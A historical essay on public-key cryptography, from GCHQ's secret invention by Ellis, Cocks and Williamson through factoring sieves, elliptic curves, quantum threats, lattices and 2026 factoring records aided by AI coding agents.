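James Ellis, a physicist by training, worked from 1965 for the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that protects British communications. According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), senior officers expected small, cheap radios to put every soldier in constant contact with his officer, and early in 1969 the military asked Ellis how to manage all the encryption keys this would require. Someone had to deliver each radio's keys by hand, store them carefully and later destroy them. Clifford Cocks, the mathematician who found the first working system, says in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that cost was the reason for the research.

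The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that the British did not see their invention as a way to manage keys, because armies distribute keys through the chain of command. But Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, begins with the "headache" that keys caused the armed forces, and his original report mentions setting keys remotely as a very useful application.

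Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that two people had to share a secret before they could communicate secretly. He changed his mind when he found a Bell Telephone Laboratories report from October 1944, which described a way to hide speech on a short telephone line. The recipient adds random noise to the line while the other person talks. Anyone tapping the line hears only noise, but the recipient knows what he added and can subtract it. Ellis concluded that two people need no shared secret if the recipient takes part in the encryption. One night in bed he asked himself whether this could work for ordinary encrypted messages, and within a few minutes he had a proof that it was possible in theory.

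### The proof with three tables

Any cipher machine that always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a table of its outputs, even if the table is too big to write down. Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, used three such tables, M1, M2 and M3, all of them public. With only five possible keys and five possible messages, they could work like this:

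1. Alice, the recipient, picks a random secret key k, say 3. The third entry in M1 is 5, so she sends Bob x = 5.
2. Bob wants to send the message 4. Column 5 of M2 reads 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, and the fourth entry is 2, so he sends 2.
3. Alice looks in column 3 of M3, which is built to reverse column 5 of M2. Its second entry is 4, so she has the message.

An eavesdropper knows the tables and has seen the numbers 5 and 2. She can search column 5 of M2 until she finds the 2, or search M1 for the 5 to learn Alice's key. If the entries are in random order, she has no quicker method. This is easy with five entries, but for a message of 100 binary digits, about twenty letters, she may have to search 2^100 entries.

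Ellis saw the objection that he was treating 2^100 trials as impossible for the eavesdropper while giving Alice and Bob tables with 2^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. He replied that nobody would build the tables. They only showed that the requirements did not contradict one another, so a compact machine that behaved like the tables might exist.

Later summaries make Ellis's proof sound stronger than it was. The 2010 plaque at Cheltenham, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ trio honoured for their work on symmetric cryptography*, credits Ellis with proving that a secret-key system is unnecessary. Singh writes that Ellis now knew there was a needle in the haystack. But in 1970 Ellis wrote that he had not yet shown a digital system to be possible, "only that it may be possible".

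The proof was still useful because it showed that logic alone did not rule out such a system, and it made clear what to look for. Ellis thought M1 was easy to make because any good generator of cipher keys would do. The difficulty was to find an M2 that Alice could reverse because she knew k, but that nobody could reverse from x. Diffie and Hellman later described much the same difficulty in the last two of their four requirements. One approach Ellis suggested was to look for a process that only someone who knew the inverse of a particular function could undo, and to use that function as M1. He ended the report by hoping that "those proficient in these matters" would find a practical solution.

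### Three years of failed attempts

GCHQ took Ellis's idea seriously. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, Cocks's 2008 slides, summarises the comments of the agency's chief mathematician, who saw no objection in principle and admired his ingenuity but could not think of a way to implement the idea. Mathematicians and engineers made several studies between 1970 and 1973, with "no useful results".

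One of Ellis's own ideas was to find two ciphers that could be removed in either order, like the locks on Hellman's strongbox, but he found no suitable ones. He wrote that he left practical versions to others because of "the weakness of my number theory".

### Cocks's solution

Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and begun a doctorate in number theory at Oxford under Bryan Birch, but left because he expected to need years before he could do something useful. About six weeks after he arrived, his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's problem. Patterson thought the idea was entertaining and did not expect him to solve it.

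In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says Patterson described the problem "in a very mathematical way", as a search for a function that is easy to do and hard to undo. Cocks had been working in number theory, so he thought of factoring. He worked out a solution that evening, and told Singh it took no more than half an hour. He hadn't realised how many people had already tried to solve the problem.

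Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November, set out the whole system. With very small primes, it works like this:

1. Alice picks two secret primes, P = 7 and Q = 11, and sends Bob their product, N = 77. Neither prime may divide the other minus 1.
2. Bob's message is 2. He computes 2^77 mod 77, which is 18, and sends it.
3. Alice uses Euclid's algorithm to find that 3 is the inverse of 7 modulo 10, and 5 is the inverse of 11 modulo 6.
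4. She finds that 18^3 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 11, and 18^5 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the message is 2.

This works because of Fermat's little theorem. Raising a number to the 77th power is the same as raising it to the 11th power and then to the 7th. By the theorem, the 11th power leaves the remainder modulo 11 unchanged, so modulo 11 Bob has in effect raised 2 to the 7th power, and Alice's exponent of 3 undoes this. The same argument works modulo 7 with the two primes exchanged.

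Cocks's system is RSA with the public exponent e equal to N. Bob needs only one number from Alice, but he has to do more work. If N has 200 digits, raising a message to the power N takes more than 660 multiplications, whereas RSA users can choose a smaller exponent, such as 1,025, which takes 11. Cocks had Alice decrypt modulo P and Q separately, a shortcut that RSA users later adopted. His system could also have produced signatures, since anyone could check Alice's signature by raising it to the power N, but his note does not mention them.

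Cocks's system fits Ellis's model exactly. Alice's secret key is the pair of primes, and M1, where Ellis had imagined a key generator, is simply multiplication. The mathematics was elementary, and Cocks used nothing from his doctoral work on elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory.

Cocks overestimated the difficulty of factoring. He put the eavesdropper's work at roughly the fourth root of N, which is 10^50 steps for a 200-digit number. Four years later, Rivest and colleagues gave figures for a faster method that come to about 10^23 steps. This was still far beyond any computer of the time, but a user who relied on Cocks's estimate could have chosen primes much too small.

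Singh reports that Cocks later thought his discovery might have disappointed Hardy. The discovery, made thirty-three years after the *Apology*, is a better candidate for a "warlike purpose" than Diffie and Hellman's paper because the problem came from the armed forces, but GCHQ did not use the system.

### Williamson's two methods

Malcolm Williamson had been a friend of Cocks since school, and the two had represented Britain together at the 1968 International Mathematical Olympiad. When Cocks explained his system, Williamson did not believe it could work. He took the problem home, which was against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a flaw but found a second solution instead.

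Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, dated 21 January, supplied the kind of cipher Ellis had wanted, in which two encryptions can be removed in either order. Suppose Bob and Alice work modulo the prime 31, and Bob's message is 3 and his secret exponent is 7. He sends 3^7 mod 31, which is 17. Alice raises this to her secret exponent, 19, and sends back the result, 24. Bob removes his exponent by raising 24 to the power 13, the inverse of 7 modulo 30, and sends the result, 12. Alice's exponent is its own inverse modulo 30, so she raises 12 to the power 19 and gets the original message, 3.

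Williamson, though, described the method with a shift register, a circuit in many cipher machines of the time, rather than starting from modular arithmetic. The digits in the register at a given moment are called its fill. In the four-digit register described earlier, the fill 0001 becomes 0011, then 0111, and after nine steps it is 0110. GCHQ's cryptographers already knew the "distance problem", which is to find how many steps separate two fills. If each fill is treated as an element of a finite field, each step multiplies it by a fixed element, so the distance is a discrete logarithm. Williamson therefore got from GCHQ's equipment the same hard problem that Hellman got from Gill's suggestion.

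Williamson's second method was the key exchange that Hellman found in May 1976. Singh's account implies that Williamson discovered it on the evening he tried to refute Cocks, but the January 1974 paper contains only the three-message method. Cocks dates the second method to the autumn of 1974, and Ellis also recalled that Williamson thought of it long before he wrote it down. Williamson did so in August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, three months after Hellman's discovery and three months before Diffie and Hellman published it. Cocks and Ellis are probably right, but the claim that Williamson was first depends on their memories, whereas a dated note documents Cocks's priority over RSA.

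Some official accounts misattribute the work. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, written for their admission to the agency's Hall of Honor in 2021, credits Ellis with the factoring system of 1973 and Cocks only with designing protocols. Ellis's history and Cocks's note both contradict this. The error obscures an instructive fact, that Ellis could state the problem but needed someone with different training to solve it. People often credited Ellis with the key exchange too, because he had described it inside GCHQ, but in his history he insisted that it was Williamson's.

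### Why GCHQ did not use the inventions

CESG investigated how to build a system and preferred Williamson's approach for engineering reasons. But the computers of the 1970s were too slow, and Cocks told Chalkdust that even special-purpose hardware would have been very slow. Since the aim was to save money, he thinks GCHQ was right at the time to decide the idea cost too much.

In his 1976 paper, Williamson estimated that one exchange would take about 13 million basic steps, or roughly five minutes on a minicomputer, and would produce 1,600 binary digits of key. He planned to add these digits directly to a message, using one digit of key for each digit of the message. Five minutes is a long time to spend on encrypting 1,600 digits. But 1,600 digits would also make 28 keys for a cipher like DES, and each of those could protect many messages. Ellis had mentioned remote key setting six years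 earlier, but Williamson did not consider this use in his paper. If he had, the computing time might have looked less discouraging.

CESG also worried about authentication. Ellis had noted in 1970 that an interceptor could pose as the recipient if he kept the real recipient from taking part, and Cocks's and Williamson's systems did not prevent this. Diffie and Hellman's work included signatures and a public directory. When Ellis read one of their early papers, which described public-key cryptography without an example, he remarked, "They are where I started in 1969." But Cocks says the same paper showed Ellis how to solve the authentication problem. So Schneier was right that GCHQ had missed digital signatures, though he was wrong about key management.

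By 1976 Williamson had also "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he could not prove that his method was secure. He wanted someone who knew more number theory to choose a suitable field, and he regretted that he did not know enough to follow the published work on computational complexity. In *Going to War over Prime Numbers* (1999), the journalist Campbell argued that an academic in this position could have consulted experts anywhere in the world, while Williamson could not. Wider consultation would have given him more critics, but no expert could have given him the proof he wanted, because nobody had one. Academic cryptographers published their systems without such a proof, for others to attack.

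GCHQ shared the work with allied intelligence agencies but not with many people who could have used it. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American*. By 1986 RSA was running in sealed monitoring equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Cocks learned of RSA when he happened to read about it in *Scientific American* over lunch.

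According to Singh, GCHQ's managers had ruled out a patent because it would reveal the work and because they doubted that anyone could patent an algorithm. Williamson later wanted to go public to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but the managers overruled him. In 1982 Diffie, who had heard rumours, visited Ellis and asked him how he had invented public-key cryptography. Ellis replied, "You people did much more with it than we did."

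GCHQ considered releasing the story in 1984, but dropped the plan amid the embarrassment over *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a retired intelligence officer. It released the story in December 1997, the month after Ellis died, partly because Cocks was about to speak at a conference on other work on RSA and someone might have asked whether he had invented it.

At first GCHQ released only electronic texts of the papers. Campbell reports that Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, found this unsatisfactory because historians could not check whether anyone had altered the wording or dates. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported that the agency had published two of Ellis's 1970 papers, and a scan of the original *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, with its SECRET markings, is now available. The scan removes most of the doubt about Ellis's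 report, but not the doubt about the notes by Cocks and Williamson. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery independently.

### What GCHQ had and what it lacked

GCHQ had a mission, money and mathematicians, and from January 1970 it had a clear statement of the problem. Yet nearly four years passed before anyone there found a suitable function. At MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found theirs within about half a year of reading Diffie and Hellman's paper. The comparison favours open publication, which brought the problem to people Diffie and Hellman had not chosen. But the MIT group spent months on a determined search, and nobody knows how much time the GCHQ studies took.

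Cocks's success is good evidence that mathematical training mattered, but he differed from the earlier researchers in other ways. Patterson had given him an unusually clear version of the problem, and he was too new to know that others had failed to solve it. Cocks credits all of these. We cannot tell from one success which difference was decisive, especially since the public accounts do not record whether the earlier mathematicians knew much number theory. Williamson had also arrived recently and succeeded quickly, but he already knew from Cocks that a solution existed.

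Patterson's part is easy to overlook because he proved nothing. Ellis's report had been available inside GCHQ for years, but Cocks might never have opened it. Patterson knew both the problem and the new recruit, and could explain it in terms Cocks would understand. At Stanford, Gill did something similar when he suggested exponentiation to Diffie and Hellman. Nobody planned either conversation. Patterson was passing on a curiosity, so the case shows that such conversations can matter a great deal, but not that an organisation can produce them on purpose.

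The British inventors made their discoveries without open publication, but secrecy then cut them off from outsiders who could have tested the systems, added signatures and found customers. It is hard to say how much sooner people would have used public-key cryptography if GCHQ had published in 1974. Cocks dates the first commercial products to about 1985, and the hardware would have been slow and expensive in the 1970s either way.

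Two separate groups found the same two systems within a few years, which suggests that the discovery did not depend on one exceptional person. But both groups drew on the same old theorems and worked when computers had reached about the same stage, so the British case cannot show what would have happened without those theorems or computers. People also tell this story because the work succeeded. GCHQ presumably gave its mathematicians other problems that number theory did not solve, and it has had little reason to declassify those.

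## The number theory that cryptography called for after 1977

Before RSA, few mathematicians worked on factoring. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls that most mid-century books largely ignored the problem as trivial, because in principle anyone can factor a number by trying divisors. In 1970 it was barely possible to factor a hard number of 20 digits. RSA gave companies and governments a reason to ask how long a 200-digit number would remain unfactored. The record has since risen to 270 digits.

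Until then, cryptographers had used existing number theory. Now their needs began to influence which questions number theorists worked on. When the first systems began to look slow or unsafe, cryptographers also looked for new ones in pure mathematics.

### Factoring with two squares

Fermat's method of factoring by a difference of squares is quick only if the two factors are close together. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik popularised a more flexible version, in which the difference between the squares only has to be a multiple of the number being factored. Elkenbracht-Huizing traces this idea to Seelhoff in 1886.

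Pomerance, in *Smooth Numbers and the Quadratic Sieve*, uses the example of 1649. He subtracts it from the first three squares above it:

- 41² − 1649 = 32
- 42² − 1649 = 115
- 43² − 1649 = 200

None of the results is a square, and Fermat would have had to go on to 57². But 32 × 200 = 6,400, which is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, 1649 must divide 114² − 80² = (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194. It divides neither 34 nor 194, so each must share a factor with it. Euclid's algorithm gives 17 as the factor shared by 34 and 1649, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

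Sometimes the number divides one of the two brackets, and the attempt finds no factor. But if the number is odd and has at least two different prime factors, at least half of the possible pairs of squares reveal a factor.

Finding 32 and 200 did not take luck, since 32 = 2^5 and 200 = 2^3 × 5^2 have only small prime factors. Every exponent in their product is even, so the product is a square. The number 115 = 5 × 23 would be useless without another multiple of 23. Mathematicians call a number smooth if all its prime factors are small. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison turned the search into routine algebra by recording only whether each exponent is odd or even. Once they had more smooth numbers than there were primes on their list, some combination had to give a square. They used this method in 1970 to factor 2^128 + 1, which interested mathematicians because Fermat had believed all numbers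 of its type were prime. This work predated RSA, and no outside problem prompted it.

### From Schroeppel to the number field sieve

In the late 1970s Richard Schroeppel worked out how long such methods take. Smooth numbers are rare when the list of allowed primes is short, but a longer list requires collecting more of them. To find the best length for the list, he had to know how common smooth numbers are, which is a question in analytic number theory, Hardy's own field. Ramanujan's first letter to Hardy, in 1913, included a formula for counting the numbers whose only prime factors are 2 and 3. In 1930 Karl Dickman found the proportion of smooth numbers in simple cases. For example, about 30 per cent of numbers have no prime factor larger than their square root.

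Schroeppel needed a stronger result that nobody had proved, so he assumed it. Rodney Canfield, Paul Erdős and Pomerance proved it in 1983, in an article on an older, purely theoretical question about how many ways a number can be written as a product. So cryptographers came to need Hardy's field to estimate how safe RSA is.

Pomerance used the same kind of analysis to design a better method. He saw that most of the time was spent testing numbers that turned out not to be smooth, and in 1981 he realised he could avoid the tests. If n leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, for example, then 7 divides x² − n exactly when x leaves remainder 2 or 5. A computer can go straight to those places in the list, much as Eratosthenes crossed out multiples to find primes in the third century BC. For a 100-digit number, the formulas give about 2 × 10^15 steps for this "quadratic sieve", compared with 5 ×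 10^21 for Brillhart and Morrison's method.

Pomerance had trouble persuading anyone to try the sieve until 1982, when he convinced a group at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory with a Cray supercomputer. The group soon set factoring records. Another Sandia team had just designed and made an RSA chip that was secure only if nobody could factor numbers of about 100 digits, and the laboratory had to scrap it. In 1994 volunteers around the world used the sieve to factor the 129-digit number from Gardner's column in eight months. The column had given an estimate of 40 quadrillion years.

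The next factoring method used deeper mathematics, the theory of number fields. A number field is the system of numbers that results from adding a root of an equation, such as √−5, to the ordinary fractions. Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind developed the theory in the nineteenth century, partly because of Fermat's last theorem. In 1988 John Pollard circulated a letter explaining how to factor with number fields.

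Smaller numbers are more likely to be smooth, and Pollard found a way to make the numbers being tested much smaller. Take n = 2^512 + 1. Multiplying by 8 gives 2^515 + 8, which is m^5 + 8 for m = 2^103, so modulo n the number m behaves like a fifth root of −8. Let α be an actual fifth root of −8. For many pairs of small whole numbers a and b, Pollard considers both a − bm, which is a whole number, and a − bα, which belongs to a number field. He looks for pairs that make both numbers smooth, then combines enough of these pairs that the product of the a − bm and the product of the a − bα are both squares. Replacing α with m turns the second square into the square of a whole number, and the two squares leave the same remainder when divided by n, as in Kraitchik's method.

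The brothers Arjen and Hendrik Lenstra and Mark Manasse factored 2^512 + 1 this way in 1990. Pollard's letter covered only numbers of special forms, but on a flight to a conference in 1989, Pomerance estimated how fast a general version would be. The answer astounded him. He worked out the details with Joe Buhler and Hendrik Lenstra, and Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, contributed an important simplification. For a number of 2,048 bits (binary digits), the formulas give about 10^44 steps for the quadratic sieve and 10^35 for the number field sieve. Kummer and Dedekind had supplied the theory, but cryptography was a large part of why so many people now cared about this difference in speed.

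### Discrete logarithms

Diffie–Hellman users had the same worry, because smooth numbers also help to find discrete logarithms. This method, called index calculus after Gauss's indices, also goes back to Kraitchik. Suppose an eavesdropper wants the X for which 3^X leaves 17 modulo 31, and already knows that the discrete logarithms of 2 and 5 are 24 and 20. She multiplies 17 by 3 to get 51, which leaves 20, and 20 = 2 × 2 × 5. Therefore X + 1 equals 24 + 24 + 20 = 68, up to multiples of 30, and X is 7. With a large prime she first has to work out the logarithms of many small primes, but she can then use them against everyone who shares that large prime.

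Pollard took his idea for the number field sieve from an algorithm of this kind, and others soon adapted his sieve to discrete logarithms. In 2019 a team used about 1,000 core-years (years of work by one processor core) to factor a 240-digit number, and about 3,200 core-years to compute a discrete logarithm modulo a prime of the same length. So Diffie–Hellman and RSA need keys of about the same size.

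### Records and key lengths

Rivest and colleagues had recommended numbers of 200 digits, and researchers factored one of that length in 2005. In February 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a number from a public list of factoring challenges. Schneier (2020) reports in *RSA-250 Factored* that the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years.

That record lasted until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit number RSA-260. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Emmanuel Thomé, a mathematician who had worked on RSA-250, expected the ten extra digits to roughly triple the work. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the number field sieve, and AI coding agents helped him adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs).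 The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000.

The same month, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number named for its length of 896 bits. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped move the same software to GPUs and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Weis stressed that he had not sped up the algorithm significantly.

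Cryptographers use such records to choose key lengths. Nadia Heninger, another member of the RSA-250 team, said in UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that keeping key-length recommendations up to date requires regular records. The usual minimum for RSA is now 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that factoring a number this long would take roughly ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260, unless someone finds a better algorithm.

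Doubling the length of a key makes decryption take about eight times as long, because each multiplication takes about four times as long and there are twice as many of them. Cryptographers therefore had a reason to look for a problem on which the sieves do not work.

### Elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, for suitable a and b. Diophantus of Alexandria was looking for fractions that satisfy such equations around the third century AD. In 1922 Mordell, who later held Hardy's chair, proved that a finite number of fractional solutions on a curve generate all the others. In the 1930s Helmut Hasse, who like Mordell had no application in view, proved that the number of points modulo a prime p differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p.

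New points are generated from old ones by adding them. The line through two points meets the curve at a third, and the sum is the reflection of that third point in the x-axis. Doubling a point uses the tangent at that point instead. If the line is vertical, the sum is an extra point, O, which acts as zero. The points form a group under this addition, and, as in ordinary addition, the order doesn't matter.

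In algebraic terms, if the line through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) has slope s, the sum has

x₃ = s² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = s(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

The slope is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) for two different points, and (3x₁² + a)/(2y₁) for doubling a point. These formulas also work modulo a prime, with modular inverses in place of division.

For example, the point G = (5, 1) lies on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17. The tangent at G has slope 77/2. Modulo 17, 77 is 9 and the inverse of 2 is also 9, so the slope is 9 × 9 = 81 ≡ 13. Then x₃ = 13² − 10 = 159 ≡ 6 and y₃ = 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14 ≡ 3, so 2G = (6, 3).

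Diffie–Hellman works on the curve with repeated addition instead of powers. If Alice's secret is 2 and Bob's is 3, she sends 2G = (6, 3) and he sends 3G = (10, 6). Alice doubles his point, Bob triples hers, and both get 6G = (16, 13).

These curves were first used in cryptography to attack it. Early in 1985 Hendrik Lenstra discovered a way to factor n by doing the same arithmetic modulo n itself, where division can fail. An example with n = 1649 again uses the curve y² = x³ + 11x − 11 and the point (1, 1). The slope is 14/2 = 7, so doubling the point gives (47, −323). Doubling it again requires dividing by 2 × (−323) = −646. But 646 has no inverse modulo 1649 because the two numbers share the factor 17, which Euclid's algorithm finds. In practice one tries curve after curve until a division fails. The method works best when one of the factors is fairly small, so well-made RSA keys are safe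 from it.

Later that year Neal Koblitz, a number theorist at the University of Washington, and Victor Miller, a mathematician at IBM, independently proposed doing the key exchange on elliptic curves. The advantage is that index calculus does not seem to work there. The eavesdropper in the last example could split 20 into 2 × 2 × 5, but nobody knows a useful way to split a point on a well-chosen curve into "small" points. The best known attacks take a number of steps equal to about the square root of the number of points. Breaking a 256-bit curve therefore takes about 2^128 steps, and RSA needs a key of about 3,072 bits for the same protection.

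Miller and Koblitz used an existing theory, but choosing a safe curve also required knowing exactly how many points the curve had, and Hasse's theorem gives only a range. René Schoof published a fast way to count the points in 1985, presenting it as a way to compute square roots modulo a prime. Oliver Atkin and Noam Elkies later made it fast enough for cryptography.

Pure mathematics also provided a way to recognise insecure curves. The Weil pairing, which André Weil introduced in 1940, the year of Hardy's *Apology*, combines two points on a curve into an element of a finite field. In the early 1990s Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone used it to convert the eavesdropper's problem, for certain curves, into one that index calculus can solve. A decade later, Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin used pairings to build a system in which a person's email address can serve as their public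 key.

### Shor's algorithm

In 1994, Peter Shor discovered a weakness common to all these systems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023), he had read a paper in which Daniel Simon showed how a quantum computer could quickly solve one contrived problem. Shor extended Simon's method to finding how often a sequence repeats.

For Diffie's RSA modulus, 527, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 40 steps. Raising 2 to half that number, 20, leaves a remainder of 373, which is a square root of 1 modulo 527. Miller's method uses it to find the factor 31. This is Kraitchik's method applied to the squares of 373 and 1. For a large modulus, an ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding how many steps the remainders take to repeat.

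A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It can calculate the remainders for many exponents at once, but reading the result directly gives only one of them at random. Shor found a way to make the wrong answers cancel, so that the reading contains information about the period. The same approach finds discrete logarithms modulo a prime and on elliptic curves.

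Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to do this. Cook remarks that existing ones can't even factor 21 without cheating. But the estimated number of qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit number has fallen sharply. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) reports a 2019 estimate of about 20 million and a 2025 estimate, by Craig Gidney of Google, of under a million. In November 2026 the quantum computing company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 qubits could do it in a little over three days.

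The last two figures assume different kinds of hardware, so they are not directly comparable. Alice & Bob assume qubits that suffer one type of error only about once in a hundred years. If that error happened once an hour, they would need about 45,000 qubits. Nobody has reviewed the study, and the company is promoting its own design. Still, 45,000 is far below Gidney's figure. Nearly all the reduction since 2019 has come from better theory, and there is no large machine to test it on.

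Some of that theory came from cryptography. In 2023 Oded Regev found a variant of Shor's algorithm that needs fewer quantum operations to factor large enough numbers. He used techniques from the high-dimensional geometry that cryptographers had been studying in the hope of replacing RSA.

### A replacement that failed

One candidate for replacing RSA used elliptic curves in a different way, through isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve the addition of points. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a key exchange called SIDH, in which Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each follows a secret series of isogenies to another curve and publishes that curve. Knowing the starting and ending curves does not seem to help an eavesdropper find the isogenies between them, even with a quantum computer.

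The scheme also requires Alice and Bob to publish where their secret routes send certain points. Cryptographers knew that this revealed extra information, but for eleven years nobody could use it against the standard version. The keys were unusually short. On 5 July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept an encryption system based on SIDH under consideration in its competition for new standards.

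On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from Ernst Kani's 1997 article on curves more complicated than elliptic ones. Kani had studied a way of gluing two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional object, and had worked out when a map from that object leads to one that splits into two curves again. Castryck and Decru guess one step of the secret route and use the published points to build such an object. The result splits if the guess is right, and almost certainly does not if the guess is wrong. They can therefore find the route one step at a time instead of guessing all of it at once.

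Other mathematicians soon extended the attack to every version of SIDH. It does not affect ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography, which does not publish the kind of points the attack relies on. Jao told Ars Technica that the attack required no new mathematics and that someone could have noticed it at any time. Kani's article had been in print for fourteen years when Jao and De Feo made their proposal, but it answered a question in geometry, and few cipher designers would have had a reason to read it. An old theorem is useful to cryptographers only if someone knows both the theorem and the system. Since 2022 cryptographers have used Kani's theorem to build new signature schemes.

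### Lattices

NIST's main choice for replacing key exchange, ML-KEM, uses lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points made by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few vectors. Hermann Minkowski founded the geometry of numbers in the 1890s by using such grids to answer questions in number theory. He proved that a convex region symmetric about a lattice point, such as a disc centered on it, must contain another lattice point if the region is large enough. In the plane, any area more than four times that of one grid cell is large enough.

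For example, the vectors (66, 25) and (47, 18) generate a lattice whose cells have an area of 66 × 18 − 25 × 47 = 13. By Minkowski's theorem, some nonzero lattice point lies within about 4.1 of the origin, although both vectors are far longer. Repeatedly subtracting one vector from another, as in Euclid's algorithm, gives (1, −1), which is five times the first vector minus seven times the second. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to find a short vector in several hundred dimensions, where Minkowski's theorem still guarantees that one exists.

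Cryptographers first used lattices to break cryptosystems. In 1982 the Lenstra brothers and László Lovász published a method for finding fairly short vectors in a lattice, which they used to factor polynomials. Cryptanalysts soon used it to attack Merkle's knapsack system and its successors. As Diffie and Hellman had warned, the hardness of the knapsack problem's worst cases did not protect the lists of numbers used as keys in practice.

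In 1996 Miklós Ajtai, a computer scientist at IBM, found a way round this. He described a method of choosing lattices at random and proved that anyone who could find short vectors in them could also solve certain problems in every lattice, including the worst. No such proof exists for factoring. In 2005 Regev based an encryption system on a related problem, learning with errors, which works like this:

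1. Alice's secret is a pair of numbers, 7 and 12, and everyone works modulo 101. She publishes several sums that are slightly wrong. For instance, 10 × 7 + 3 × 12 = 106 leaves 5, but she publishes 10, 3 and the answer 6. Similarly, 61 × 7 + 8 × 12 leaves 18, but she publishes 61, 8 and 19.
2. Bob wants to send a single bit. He picks some of the sums at random and adds them up. If he picks these two, he gets 71, 11 and 25. To send 0 he leaves the last number alone, and to send 1 he adds 50, about half of 101. He sends 71, 11 and 75.
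3. Alice calculates 71 × 7 + 11 × 12, which leaves 23. The difference from 75 is 52, which is near 50, so the bit is 1. If it had been near 0, the bit would have been 0.

Without the errors, anyone could find 7 and 12 by school algebra. With hundreds of unknowns, the algebra magnifies the errors too much for this to work, and the eavesdropper must instead find a lattice point near a given point. Regev proved that a method for doing so would also give a quantum method for solving worst-case lattice problems.

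ML-KEM uses a more compact version of this scheme, with lattices that have extra structure. Nobody has proved that the structure is harmless, and Ajtai's and Regev's theorems are too loose to justify the particular key sizes. ML-KEM also uses older number theory to multiply quickly. It works modulo the prime 3,329, which is 13 × 256 + 1. Because this prime has a primitive root, some number has powers that repeat every 256 steps modulo 3,329, and the fast multiplication uses those powers.

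Minkowski was studying whole numbers, and Ajtai and Regev were working on both cryptography and complexity theory. The designers of ML-KEM worked to NIST's specification. NIST published ML-KEM as a standard in August 2024. That November, a NIST draft proposed deprecating 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallowing RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also set 2035 as the date for completing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Organisations with long-lived secrets have a reason to move sooner, because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption.

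### What AI systems contributed in 2026

The September factoring records were engineering achievements, and AI systems helped write the code. The more important theoretical result that autumn came from researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, who worked without AI and found a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the modulus. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that, if the result survives peer review, the attack reduces the work for a 1,024-bit key from 2^80 operations to 2^65, and for a 2,048-bit key from 2^112 to 2^90. According to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), the researchers built on a 2007 variant of the number field sieve and wrote all the code by hand.

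The attack does not threaten most uses of RSA, because it works only if the attacker can first get the key's owner, or a device that holds the key, to process an enormous number of chosen values without the usual formatting. It also does not refute the conjecture by Rivest and colleagues that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring, because they had in mind an attacker who has only the public key. But it shows that the difference between the two problems, which had seemed only theoretical, can matter in practice.

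In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with researchers from the same two institutions, improved on this kind of attack. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a 1,600-fold improvement for forging certain signatures with 1,024-bit keys. The agents also found a way to attack many such keys together with less computation. Keys of that length were already obsolete, and 2,048-bit keys are unaffected, according to the report.

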